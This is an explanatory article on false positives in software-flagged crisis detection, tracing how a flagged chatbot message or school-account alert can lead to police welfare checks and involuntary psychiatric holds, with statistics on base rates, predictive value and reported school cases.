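# False positives in crisis intervention: how a flagged message can lead to a police welfare check or an emergency psychiatric hold

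## How a flagged message can lead to police and a psychiatric hold

Crisis intervention is the effort to reach someone who may be about to die by suicide or hurt another person. It used to start when a friend, teacher or doctor noticed the risk, but now it can also start with software. Schools scan what students type on school accounts, social networks scan posts, AI companies scan conversations with chatbots, and some crisis text lines scan incoming messages to decide who needs an answer first. When the software finds words that may show a risk of self-harm or violence, it flags the message. The flagged message may then be escalated, which means passed to someone who can act, such as a reviewer, a parent or the police. Escalation can end with the person in a hospital that will not let them leave. Some of these interventions save lives, but others involve people who were never in danger.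 Nearly all the evidence about either kind comes from the United States.

### One message, step by step

Maya and her message are invented, but the procedures in this example are real. Those for ChatGPT are as OpenAI described them in spring 2026. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, describes Pennsylvania's procedures for psychiatric emergencies.

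Maya is 24 and lives alone in Pittsburgh. Late on a Wednesday night she writes to ChatGPT: "I'm done. After Friday nobody will have to put up with me anymore." Friday is her last day at a job she hates. Earlier in the week she told ChatGPT that she feels worthless and can't sleep.

**The flag.** Software screens messages first because there are too many for people to review. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to OpenAI data in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The software can use only Maya's message and her earlier chats, so it can't account for what happens on Friday unless she mentioned it. Whether it flags her depends on a threshold that people at the company set in advance.

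Some months ago Maya named her sister as her "trusted contact", an optional feature that OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A notice on her screen now warns her that the company may alert her sister, and suggests ways to start the conversation with her sister herself. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case and aims to finish in under an hour. That may be optimistic, since Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up. OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its reviewers read flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The company doesn't describe any step where a reviewer speaks to the user.

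Maya's sister gets a brief message that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, with a request to check in with Maya. To protect Maya's privacy, it contains no part of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that such a notice may not exactly match what the person is going through. The sister is two hours' drive away and has only about a sentence of information. She phones, but Maya is asleep with her phone off, so the sister calls 911.

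A **welfare check**, also called a wellness check, is a visit, usually by police, to see whether someone is safe. The officers know what the sister told the dispatcher, which is roughly what she learned from the notice. They wake Maya, who is frightened, cries, and admits that she wrote the message. In Pennsylvania, an officer can decide alone that she must go for a psychiatric evaluation.

The sister could instead have called a public hotline, where a government delegate decides whether the case merits an evaluation. Emanuel and colleagues found that delegates approve 84% of calls, but they may refuse when the caller did not personally see the behavior or hear the words. They might well refuse a sister who had only a one-line notification, while the police route has no such screening.

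Police drive Maya to a hospital emergency department, where a physician has to decide whether mental illness currently makes her a danger to herself or others. The physician talks to Maya and whoever referred her, and watches how Maya behaves. The physician does not have to be a psychiatrist, or consult one, to commit her.

If the physician sees no such danger, Maya goes home, almost certainly with a referral to voluntary outpatient care. If the physician does see it, the hospital can keep her for up to five days on that judgment alone. This is an emergency hold, a short detention for psychiatric evaluation or treatment without consent and before any full court hearing. Involuntary hospitalization is admission to a psychiatric ward without consent, under either an emergency hold or a later court order. To keep Maya longer, the hospital must go to court, where a magistrate can add 20 days,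 with extensions of 90 or 180 days possible after that. Other states have their own legal tests and time limits.

Doctors hospitalize most of the people they evaluate. *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary by the same researchers on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that Allegheny County doctors near the lenient end hospitalize 64% of the people they evaluate, and those near the strict end hospitalize 93%.

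The reviewers had read what Maya wrote but had never met her. Her sister and the two police officers had only a single vague sentence to work from. The physician met Maya but had no transcript, unless she chose to hand over her phone. None of them did anything unreasonable, and each could assume that the next person would know more.

### How each kind of flag reaches the police

The four places where flags arise connect to the police in different ways.

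WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* reports that monitoring products on school accounts, such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, notify school officials and sometimes the police directly. On social networks, company reviewers who think a user is in immediate danger can ask local emergency services to visit. On crisis text lines, a counselor who believes a life is at immediate risk can send emergency services. If the texter has not agreed, this is called dispatch without consent, though the lines often call it active rescue.

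Chatbots are an exception. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Under its April 2026 policy, it notifies police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to *others*. For teenagers, the company said in *Introducing parental controls* that it was working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in danger and no parent could be reached. So for an adult like Maya, the police come because a relative called them, and the company's part ends with the notification.

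### Three kinds of false positive

A false positive, in what follows, is an intervention that was not warranted. That can be so for three quite different reasons.

Some false positives occur because the software or a reader misunderstands a message. WUSF reported that one batch of Gaggle alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, included more than 200 homework assignments. Maya's message about her last day at work was also misread.

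A *misjudged person* is someone whose words everyone reads correctly but whose danger they overestimate. Suppose Maya had meant that she has often thought about dying for years, but has no intention of acting on it and has a therapist who knows. The flag would accurately reflect what she wrote, but sending her to the emergency department for the night would still be a mistake.

Sometimes a flagged message warrants a response, but the response is excessive. A 13-year-old in Tennessee, teased by friends about her tan, joked in a school-monitored chat about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same day. According to her family's lawsuit, she was strip-searched and spent the night in juvenile detention. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment".

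The Tennessee case also shows why people can disagree about who made the error in a single event. The girl's mother blamed the software for picking out words and ignoring their context, which would make the alert a false alarm. Patterson's complaint was about what the adults did with the alert. If that is right, the alert was fine and the false alarm was the arrest.

Accurate counts of false positives can differ widely depending on which errors they include. For example, a hypothetical school acts on 100 alerts in a year. In 50 of them, the text was homework, lyrics or a joke. In 35, the student really had written about wanting to die but was in no near-term danger. The other 15 students were in danger, but the school sent the police for five of them when a talk with a counselor would have been enough. Counting only the misread messages gives 50 false positives. Adding the students whose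 danger was overestimated gives 85, and adding the excessive responses gives 90.

Real figures seldom include that breakdown. Records from Lawrence show that the school district judged nearly two-thirds of 1,200 alerts over ten months to be "nonissues." The district took the other 400 or so seriously, but the figure doesn't show how many of those students were in danger or whether the response was appropriate.

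Researchers who test flagging software use a narrower set of terms:

- The *base rate* is how common the predicted event is among everyone scanned.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of people truly at risk whom the system flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are truly at risk. It can be very low even for a good system when the event is rare.

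All of these describe who gets flagged. An excessive response does not show up in any of them.

The opposite error is a false negative, in which the system does not flag a person in danger or nobody acts to help them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and keeping them from her therapist, parents and best friend.

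### Why most false positives cannot be proved

Suppose the physician holds Maya for five days, and a month later she is alive and well. The hold may have saved her, or she may never have needed it. Nobody can tell which from her survival, because nobody can observe what would have happened if she had stayed home.

Of these errors, only a misread message is easy to confirm, because anyone can open the file and see that it was homework. An excessive response is harder to establish, since it means arguing about what a gentler one would have achieved. When a person has been misjudged, there is usually no evidence of the mistake, and even Maya can't be sure what she would have done.

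Mistaken releases are therefore much more visible than mistaken holds. If a physician releases someone who then dies, there is a grieving family and possibly a lawsuit, but holding someone who would have been fine leaves no evidence of a mistake. In MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025), Awais Aftab, a psychiatrist at Case Western Reserve University, described the result as "defensive decision-making", in which doctors admit doubtful cases because they fear liability. The same incentive presumably affects everyone earlier in the chain. OpenAI has openly said that it expects to raise some false alarms about teenagers and thinks that is better than staying silent. That position is easy to defend when the alarm is a text message to a parent, but harder to defend with each step after that.

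Comparing people doctors held with people they released does not solve the problem, because doctors hold the people who look worse, and those patients would probably have fared worse even without a hold.

Emanuel and colleagues got around this for groups of patients, though not for individuals. In an Allegheny County emergency department, the next available physician takes the case, so which physician evaluates a patient is close to random within a given hospital and shift. For example, a lenient doctor might hold 64 of 100 patients and a strict one 93 of 100, even though the two groups of patients are alike on average. If the strict doctor's patients do worse over the following months, the 29 extra holds are the likely cause, provided that the two doctors don't also differ in some other way that affects patients.

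The comparison is informative only about people whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would release, about 43% of those evaluated. The researchers estimated that, on average, a hold raised these people's risk of the harms it was meant to prevent. This is strong evidence that many of these holds were mistakes, but it doesn't show which ones, and it comes from a single county.

### How many holds there are, and how many start with a flag

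The usual figure for the United States is 1.2 million involuntary hospitalizations a year. Emanuel and colleagues credit it to Lee and Cohen's *Incidences of Involuntary Psychiatric Detentions in 25 U.S. States* (2020). Lee and Cohen found 591,402 emergency detentions in 2014 in 24 states with just over half the country's population, a rate of 357 per 100,000 people. They offered no national total, but applying that rate to the whole country gives about 1.2 million.

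So the number is an extrapolation, and its label is slightly inaccurate. Lee and Cohen counted detentions, which can include cases where a hospital examined someone and then released them. They also mostly counted events rather than people, and some people are detained more than once a year. In Florida the number of different people detained was 78% of the number of detentions, and in Colorado it was about 90%. At those ratios, 1.2 million detentions would mean roughly a million people.

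The true total could be well above or below 1.2 million. Many states' counts leave out some hospitals. Colorado, for example, found 18,701 additional holds over eight months of 2018 at facilities its official figures had left out. MindSite News calls 1.2 million a very rough estimate and a likely underestimate. A newer count suggests a lower total. Mustafa Karakus and colleagues gathered data from 32 states and the District of Columbia for 2010 to 2022 and found an average of about 214 commitments per 100,000, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Civil Commitment Rates Vary Dramatically Across States* (2025). Applying that rate to the whole country gives a rough total of 700,000. But the state rates ranged from 13.5 in Tennessee to 876 in Florida, and the researchers attributed most of that gap to how states define and collect their data. The evidence supports little more than a range from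 several hundred thousand to a bit over a million.

Nobody knows what share of these holds began with a software flag, because the records aren't designed to show it. In the Allegheny County sample, friends and family started 48.8% of the referrals, police officers 22.5% and medical professionals 17.5%. Maya's hold would be recorded as a police referral, with no mention of the chatbot.

In Polk County, Florida, a school district of more than 100,000 students, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, WUSF reported. That is about one alert in seven, or 18 hospitalizations a year. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that figure. The company also gave no breakdown,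 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so it is unknown how many referrals led to a welfare check or a psychiatric hold.

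## Setting the threshold for a flag

Most detection software scores each message or conversation and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are fine.

### How software picks out a message

The simplest method is to flag any message that contains a word or phrase from a keyword list, such as "suicide" or "kill myself". This takes little computing power, and anyone can see why the software flagged a given message. But Maya's message about Friday would match nothing on a typical list, while an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* might match several times.

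A trained classifier can handle wording that nobody thought to list. Developers collect thousands of messages, have people label each one as showing risk or not, and adjust the program until its scores closely match the labels. Maya's message could easily score high because it resembles messages that those people would have labeled as risky. But a classifier often scores one message at a time, so an earlier remark about leaving her job might not affect the score.

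Newer systems use a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, to read the whole conversation. Developers write instructions that describe what counts as risk, and the model assesses the conversation against them. If Maya had mentioned her last day at work, the model could connect it to Friday. It could also connect Friday to her saying that she feels worthless, which would raise the score.

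A system can now consider earlier conversations when it assesses a message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier chats that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. These notes help when a request looks harmless on its own but not alongside what the user wrote last week. They could presumably make an innocent remark look worse than it is, too.

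Some services combine these methods. Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, has a fast classifier designed to miss as little as possible, followed by a slower language model that filters out false alarms. If the second step confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The chatbot can also suggest a crisis line on its own. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an Ash user who had a private code that used shapes for things like suicidal thoughts and colors for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot recognized the code and gave the user crisis resources.

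### What the software learns to match

These systems usually learn to match people's judgments about text rather than to predict who will attempt suicide, since a company that runs a chatbot seldom finds out which users later do.

It is easier to judge whether a conversation mentions suicide or self-harm than to decide what to do about it. In the Ash study, psychologists decided whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and two of them agreed 97% of the time. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies to people in distress agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Because labels like those in the Ash study record only whether the subject is present, software can match them perfectly and still flag people who are in no immediate danger.

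Several kinds of writing are hard for all three methods because the words are the same as in a real crisis:

- **Irony.** "This exam is going to kill me" is a complaint about an exam.
- **Fiction and lyrics.** The despair may be vivid, but it belongs to a character or a songwriter.
- **Schoolwork.** A student may be writing about *Hamlet*, or about suicide prevention.
- **Past events.** Someone describing an attempt ten years ago may use nearly the same sentence as someone describing last night.

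A system that reads the whole conversation has an advantage here because its input includes the student's request for help with an essay. But developers can't simply exempt stories and homework, because people sometimes present a real intention as fiction or research. Past events pose a similar problem. Ash may show its crisis banner to someone who is discussing suicide only as part of their history, even while the chatbot continues an ordinary conversation. This is sensible for a banner, since an unnecessary one barely inconveniences the user, but it would be a poor choice if the same flag went to the police.

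### Why most flags for a rare event are wrong

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025) put this at about 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer percentage. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same share would now be at least 1.5 million people.

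The estimate comes from detection software, so it wrongly includes some people and misses others. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. It also acknowledged that catching a useful share of them means accepting some false positives, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease.

To work through the disease comparison, suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test will probably find the one who is sick, but it will also flag about 100 who are healthy, so only about 1% of those flagged have the disease.

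That 1% is the positive predictive value. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The share of flags that are correct is the number of people the system flags correctly divided by the total number it flags. When very few people are in crisis, mistaken flags outnumber correct ones unless specificity is almost perfect.

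At roughly the US suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 people a year, a hypothetical service with 100 million users would lose about 270 of them to suicide each week. If its software flags 0.15% of users each week, it flags 150,000 people. Even if they include everyone who will die by suicide that week, only about 0.2% of the people flagged will do so, although the software's specificity is 99.85%.

The flag in this example is informative, since a flagged user is more than 600 times as likely to die that week as the average user. But the average user's risk is so low that the flagged user's risk is still small.

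Death within a week is also a narrow definition of danger, and many of the other flagged people may badly need help. Suicide attempts are much more common than deaths. *Predicting Lifetime Suicide Attempts in a Community Sample of Adolescents* cites a US study of 4,834 adolescents, about 4% of whom had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. If all 100 million users were teenagers with that rate, about 77,000 would attempt suicide in a given week, counting one attempt per person per year. The table shows both outcomes when the service cuts its flags by 90%.

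| What happens that week | People flagged | Assumption | Positive predictive value | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 deaths | 150,000 | Software catches everyone | 0.2% | 0 |
| 270 deaths | 15,000 | Software catches half | 0.9% | 135 |
| 77,000 attempts | 150,000 | Software catches everyone | 51% | 0 |
| 77,000 attempts | 15,000 | Every flag is correct | 100% | 62,000 |

The attempt figures strongly favor the software. Many people who attempt suicide never write about it beforehand, and adults attempt it less often than teenagers. With a rate of 1% a year instead of 4%, the 51% would fall to 13%. In the last row, which shows the best result possible with 15,000 flags, the software still misses four in five people who attempt suicide.

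### What happened when researchers tried to predict suicide

Researchers were trying to predict suicide well before chatbots existed, mostly from medical records. Their models are trained on what later happened to people, so they are a better test of whether anyone can predict suicide than software that matches labels on text is.

In 2019 Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed suicide prediction models from five countries. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* summarizes their results: most models had good overall accuracy, 0.80 or higher, but their accuracy in predicting future events was 0.01 or lower. For most models, then, no more than about one in 100 people classified as high-risk went on to have the predicted outcome. The overall figure is much higher because it largely reflects people who were never going to die by suicide.

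Later models have not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a group of people over time, the models identified 45% of the people who later died by suicide, with a specificity of 95%. The positive predictive value was 6%, even though suicide was much more common in these groups than in the general public.

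Spittal and colleagues then calculated what a model of about this quality would achieve in different populations over a year:

- For suicide in the general population, with a base rate of 0.01%, the positive predictive value would be 0.1%.
- For suicide among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, with a base rate of 2%, it would be 17%.
- For repeated self-harm in that same group, with a base rate of 16%, it would be 66%.

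The model is equally good in all three cases, and only the base rate changes. This is a reason to be wary of applying an accuracy figure from a psychiatric clinic to a school or a chatbot.

Study design can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In some studies, half the people in the sample have harmed themselves. Models for self-harm detected 82% of cases in studies that compared selected cases with controls, but only 46% in studies that followed a whole group. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias. They concluded that the models were no better than older questionnaires, and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

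More complex modeling has helped only a little. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction*, researchers flagged the 1% of mental health patients with the highest predicted risk. Their most complex model caught 18% of suicide attempts over the next 90 days, with a positive predictive value of 11%. A much simpler model caught 16%, with a positive predictive value of 10%.

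*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* shows how moving the threshold affected the prediction of deaths among US veterans within seven days of discharge. Flagging the riskiest 5% of patients caught 41% of the deaths, and about one in 530 flagged patients died. Flagging the riskiest 20% caught 79% of the deaths, but only about one in 1,100 flagged patients died. Hospitals could find nearly twice as many of the patients who would die, but they would have to follow up four times as many patients.

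Whether that is a good trade depends on the follow-up. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, which defends these models against their critics, cites an economic analysis of US primary care. It found that a safety plan and phone calls were cost-effective if the model's positive predictive value for suicide deaths was at least 0.07%, while a course of cognitive behavioral therapy required 0.2%. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a model only because most of its flags are wrong, but it supports following up with phone calls and therapy, not sending police.

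### How well software reads conversations

Most tests of software that scans messages measure whether it identifies what a clinician would, which is easier than predicting who will die. The results are mixed.

The Ash study is the most informative test for false positives because it used real conversations. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, and all the users had agreed to share their data. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them, and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. A language model that the researchers used to audit the service flagged all six, plus five others. The model's sensitivity was therefore 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its positive predictive value 55%.

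These results are good, but they are based on only six cases, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Such content appeared in 1% of these conversations, as one might expect from an app that people use for their mental health. If it appeared in only 0.15%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 15%.

The study also shows why a company changed a threshold. The researchers ran the auditing model four times on each conversation because its answers can vary. In a September 2025 sample of 10,000 conversations, they sent a conversation to clinicians if any run was positive, unless Ash's live classifier had already caught it. The clinicians read 276 conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in 45, or 16%. They couldn't sustain that much reading, so for a second sample of 10,000, from December, the researchers required three positive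 results out of four. Clinicians then read 68 conversations and confirmed 35, or 51%.

The threshold changed because of the clinicians' workload, not because of a new view about how much risk to accept. In this case the stricter rule seems to have done little harm. Across both samples, clinicians found three conversations about self-harm in which neither the classifier nor the chatbot had offered crisis resources, and all three had at least three positive results. The OpenAI reviewers Pulitzer Center described presumably face the same pressure with far more messages.

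Changing the threshold only helps if the software gives higher scores to people in greater danger. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues found a case where this did not seem to be true. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health advice tool, can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 crisis line. In January 2026 the researchers gave it 14 written cases of patients with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex.

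The banner appeared for only four of the 14 cases. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method of suicide than for patients who had one in mind, though clinicians usually treat a specific method as a sign of greater danger. In one pair of cases, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts and named a method. The banner appeared in all 16 versions, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

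These were invented patients, and OpenAI may have changed the tool since. A missing banner also doesn't mean that the written answer was careless. But the result matters for attempts to fix detection by adjusting the threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI said that some harmful content had got through because its classifier underestimated the severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds. That works if the classifier consistently scores severity too low. But if a lab result can make a suicidal patient look safe, a threshold low enough to catch that patient will also flag many people who are in less danger.

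A similar test of alerts to parents had a more disputed result. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent, and that no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so the institute suspects that they depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. Tech Times UK reported a total of two parent alerts across 450 prompts (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

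OpenAI rejected the test. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a Reuters report in which a company spokesperson said that alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests might have ended before then. The institute answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. If the institute is right about accumulated history, the design would reduce false alarms from a single dark joke, but it would also miss a teenager who first mentions suicide when already in immediate danger.

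Chatbots that rate how urgent a case is sometimes overestimate the urgency and sometimes underestimate it. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the evidence, found that they agreed reasonably well with clinicians about very low and very high risk but failed on the levels in between. In one study it covers, GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, recommended hospitalization for every veteran described to it, however mild the case. A newer test, *Large language models for late-life depression*, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao recommended too little urgency in 10% to 22% of their answers and too much in 8% to 11%.

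OpenAI's tests are less help with false positives. In May 2026 the company reported that giving ChatGPT more context had improved its rate of safe responses by 50% in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the safety summaries. Both results concern the chatbot's replies, not how many people the software wrongly sends to a human reviewer.

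### Whose words the software misreads

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A keyword list that includes "gay" or "queer", perhaps to catch bullying, will also flag LGBTQ teenagers who are talking about themselves. A classifier can misread a dialect or slang if the people who labeled its training messages didn't know it. In online slang, for example, "I'm dead" often means that something is very funny.

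Small differences in specificity have a large effect on how many students are wrongly flagged. Suppose software monitors two groups of 100,000 students, each with 1,000 at risk, and catches every at-risk student. If its specificity is 99% for one group and 98% for the other, it wrongly flags 990 students in the first group and 1,980 in the second, so twice as many students in the second group have to explain themselves to an adult when they were not at risk.

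There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with crisis flags. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared patients by race and sex, but they studied the urgency of ChatGPT Health's medical advice in general. The tool recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. That difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer such errors for Black patients to 14 points more. The researchers changed each patient's stated race but not the way the patient wrote, so their test could not have detected a problem with dialect.

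## Acting on alerts from students' school accounts

In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, 88% of teachers said their school tracks what students do online, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. The software scans mostly schoolwork, in email, chats and shared documents on school accounts and often in web searches on school laptops.

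The best public record of flags that ended in involuntary hospitalization also comes from schools, largely because reporters requested district documents and watched recordings of school board meetings.

### From the software to the school

Gaggle (2021) explained its procedure in a letter to three US senators. Its software looks for keywords and uses a classifier trained on items that Gaggle's reviewers had labeled as concerning or irrelevant. When the software flags something, a reviewer reads the surrounding text and discards the item if it looks like a false alarm. Otherwise a second reviewer decides how serious and urgent it is. Gaggle phones the school about urgent items and emails it about the rest.

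Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert* and GoGuardian's *Escalation Lists* describe similar procedures that differ mainly in what prompts a phone call and what happens if nobody answers.

| Product | When reviewers phone the school | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaggle | Immediate threat to a student or someone else | After three attempts, Gaggle asks police for a welfare check if a child's life seems to be in imminent danger |
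| Lightspeed Alert | Imminent threat, with signs such as a plan, access to a weapon or a goodbye letter | Reviewers work through the school's contact list, then call local police |
| GoGuardian Beacon 24/7 | Confirmed signs that a student is actively planning suicide | Reviewers call a "Last Responder", someone the school has chosen who must answer at any hour |

According to a GoGuardian sales sheet, the company's reviewers receive such an alert, review it and start contacting the school in less than three and a half minutes on average. That speed could save a life, but it leaves little time to work out what a student meant.

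The reviewers also know very little about the student. At Gaggle, most of them can't see a name, grade or school, which protects privacy and is supposed to prevent bias. They can't know what the student's class is reading, either. Reason (2024), citing a New York Times report from Neosho, Missouri, describes students flagged for messages about hunting trips and for *The Importance of Being Earnest*. One Neosho administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts triggered by students researching suicide for a class. Someone at the school can resolve that kind of alert in minutes.

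In Stateline's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety*, a school's contact person says her role is to decide whether to meet with the student or call the student's home. One of her false alarms involved a student who had looked up song lyrics.

*7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure*, a policy proposed by the school district BPS101, would require the principal to read every "high" alert by the end of the school day. The principal would close harmless alerts and pass the rest to student services. If an alert is "imminent" and the student is on campus, the school would find them at once. The school would involve police only when needed.

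For *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025), O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss studied the websites of the 14 monitoring companies they could find. Ten (71%) said they used AI to flag students' activity, and the other four did not explain how their automated flagging worked. Only six (43%) described a team of people who review the alerts. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, said their own staff respond to crises after hours, which can include contacting police.

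These figures show what companies advertised in the first half of 2024, and at least two of them are probably too low. The study lists Gaggle as having no human reviewers, although Gaggle had described its review team to the senators in detail. Counting Gaggle would bring the total with human reviewers to seven of 14. The study doesn't list Lightspeed among the companies that may contact police, but Lightspeed says on its website that its reviewers will do so if a threat is imminent and no school contact answers.

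### What changes at night and on weekends

Twelve of the 14 companies monitor students around the clock, wherever they are. During the school day, an adult who knows the student can walk down the hall and ask about a message. At night the student is at home and the principal is probably asleep, so the district has to decide in advance who will respond. Districts have made very different choices:

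- In Bethel, Connecticut, calls about imminent threats after 9 p.m. go to the district's central office, the police or both, according to Bethel Public Schools' *Lightspeed Alert*.
- In Baltimore, police responded to GoGuardian Beacon alerts when school staff were unavailable, WHYY reported.
- In Richardson, Texas, the school district, RISD, has staff ask local police for a "well-check" when a student is in crisis after hours, whether or not software raised the alarm. Officers take the student to a hospital if necessary.
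- One district emails parents directly, even in the middle of the night, and tells them to check on their child immediately, as GFSD's *FAQs on Parent/Guardian alerts about self-harm searches* explains.

Gaggle has described two versions of its after-hours service. In the version Gaggle (2026) announced in January, a crisis counselor contacts the parent when a student seems to be in immediate danger, and the school hears about it the next school day. In the version described on an undated company page, Gaggle notifies local authorities, who decide whether to make a welfare check. The company adapts the service to each district, so both versions may be in use. If so, the same message could lead to a counselor's call in one district and a police visit in another.

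Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* quotes a New York Times account of a police visit to a family in Fairfield County, Connecticut. Around midnight, the parents missed a call on their landline. Fifteen minutes later, three officers rang the doorbell and asked to see their 17-year-old daughter, whom monitoring software had flagged as being at urgent risk. The flagged words came from a poem she had written years earlier. The officers realized this within a few minutes, but her mother called the visit "one of the worst experiences of her life."

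A second phone call might have been enough, but the delay could have mattered a great deal if the girl had been in danger.

### What the Associated Press found

The most detailed public figures come from Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation from August 2025. Its records from Lawrence, Kansas, show that school officials dismissed almost two-thirds of about 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months.

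Homework set off over 200 of the dismissed alerts, only about a quarter of the total. Gaggle also flagged a student who was editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health". Students in a photography class had to go to the principal's office because the software had detected nudity in their pictures. The pictures had already disappeared from their school accounts, but some students had copies that proved the software wrong. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

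Gaggle says that trained reviewers check every concern before it reaches a district, so these mistakes remained after human review. Even so, one alert in three deserving attention is a fairly good rate for something as rare as a suicidal crisis. Whether it is good enough depends on what happens to the students flagged by mistake. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a short talk with a counselor, but much more if it leads to a police visit at midnight.

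An alert can deserve attention without being an emergency. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if it had detected 100 in the ten months, that would be only one alert in 12.

In Polk County, Florida, 72 of nearly 500 alerts over four years, or about one in seven, led to an involuntary hospitalization under the Baker Act. This state law allows authorities to require a psychiatric evaluation.

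We can't tell from this rate how many of the 72 were mistakes, because it would be one in seven whether all of those students had been about to attempt suicide or none had. We would need to know what the students wrote, what the examiners found and how soon each student went home. The totals that the Associated Press got from officers speaking at public board meetings don't include those details. Some of the 72 may have been evaluated and released without a longer stay.

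The rate also doesn't show whether the district was right about the other 430 or so alerts. Some were presumably false alarms, but others may have involved students in serious danger whose parents took them to a hospital voluntarily.

It's also unlikely that one in seven of *all* Gaggle alerts in Polk ended this way. According to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report*, the company sent districts 482,203 alerts in the 2024–25 school year, including 26,855 emergency phone calls. Gaggle covers just over 6 million students. At those rates, a district of Polk's size, with about 100,000 students, would get about 8,000 alerts a year, around 450 of them by phone, but Polk's safety program received only about 125. Unless the district monitored only a small share of its students, the program probably saw only the most serious cases, and the hospitalization rate for all alerts was probably much lower.

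*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times that Value the Markets reprinted, reports that nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year. That was about 10% of enrollment, compared with about one in four students at the district's arts school. The rate there may be higher because arts students have more crises than other teenagers, but also because they probably write more fiction. One of them had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

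### When the flag ends in an arrest

All the arrests described in the Associated Press investigation began with apparent threats to other people. Schools have less freedom to respond gently to a threat of violence than to a sign of suicide risk.

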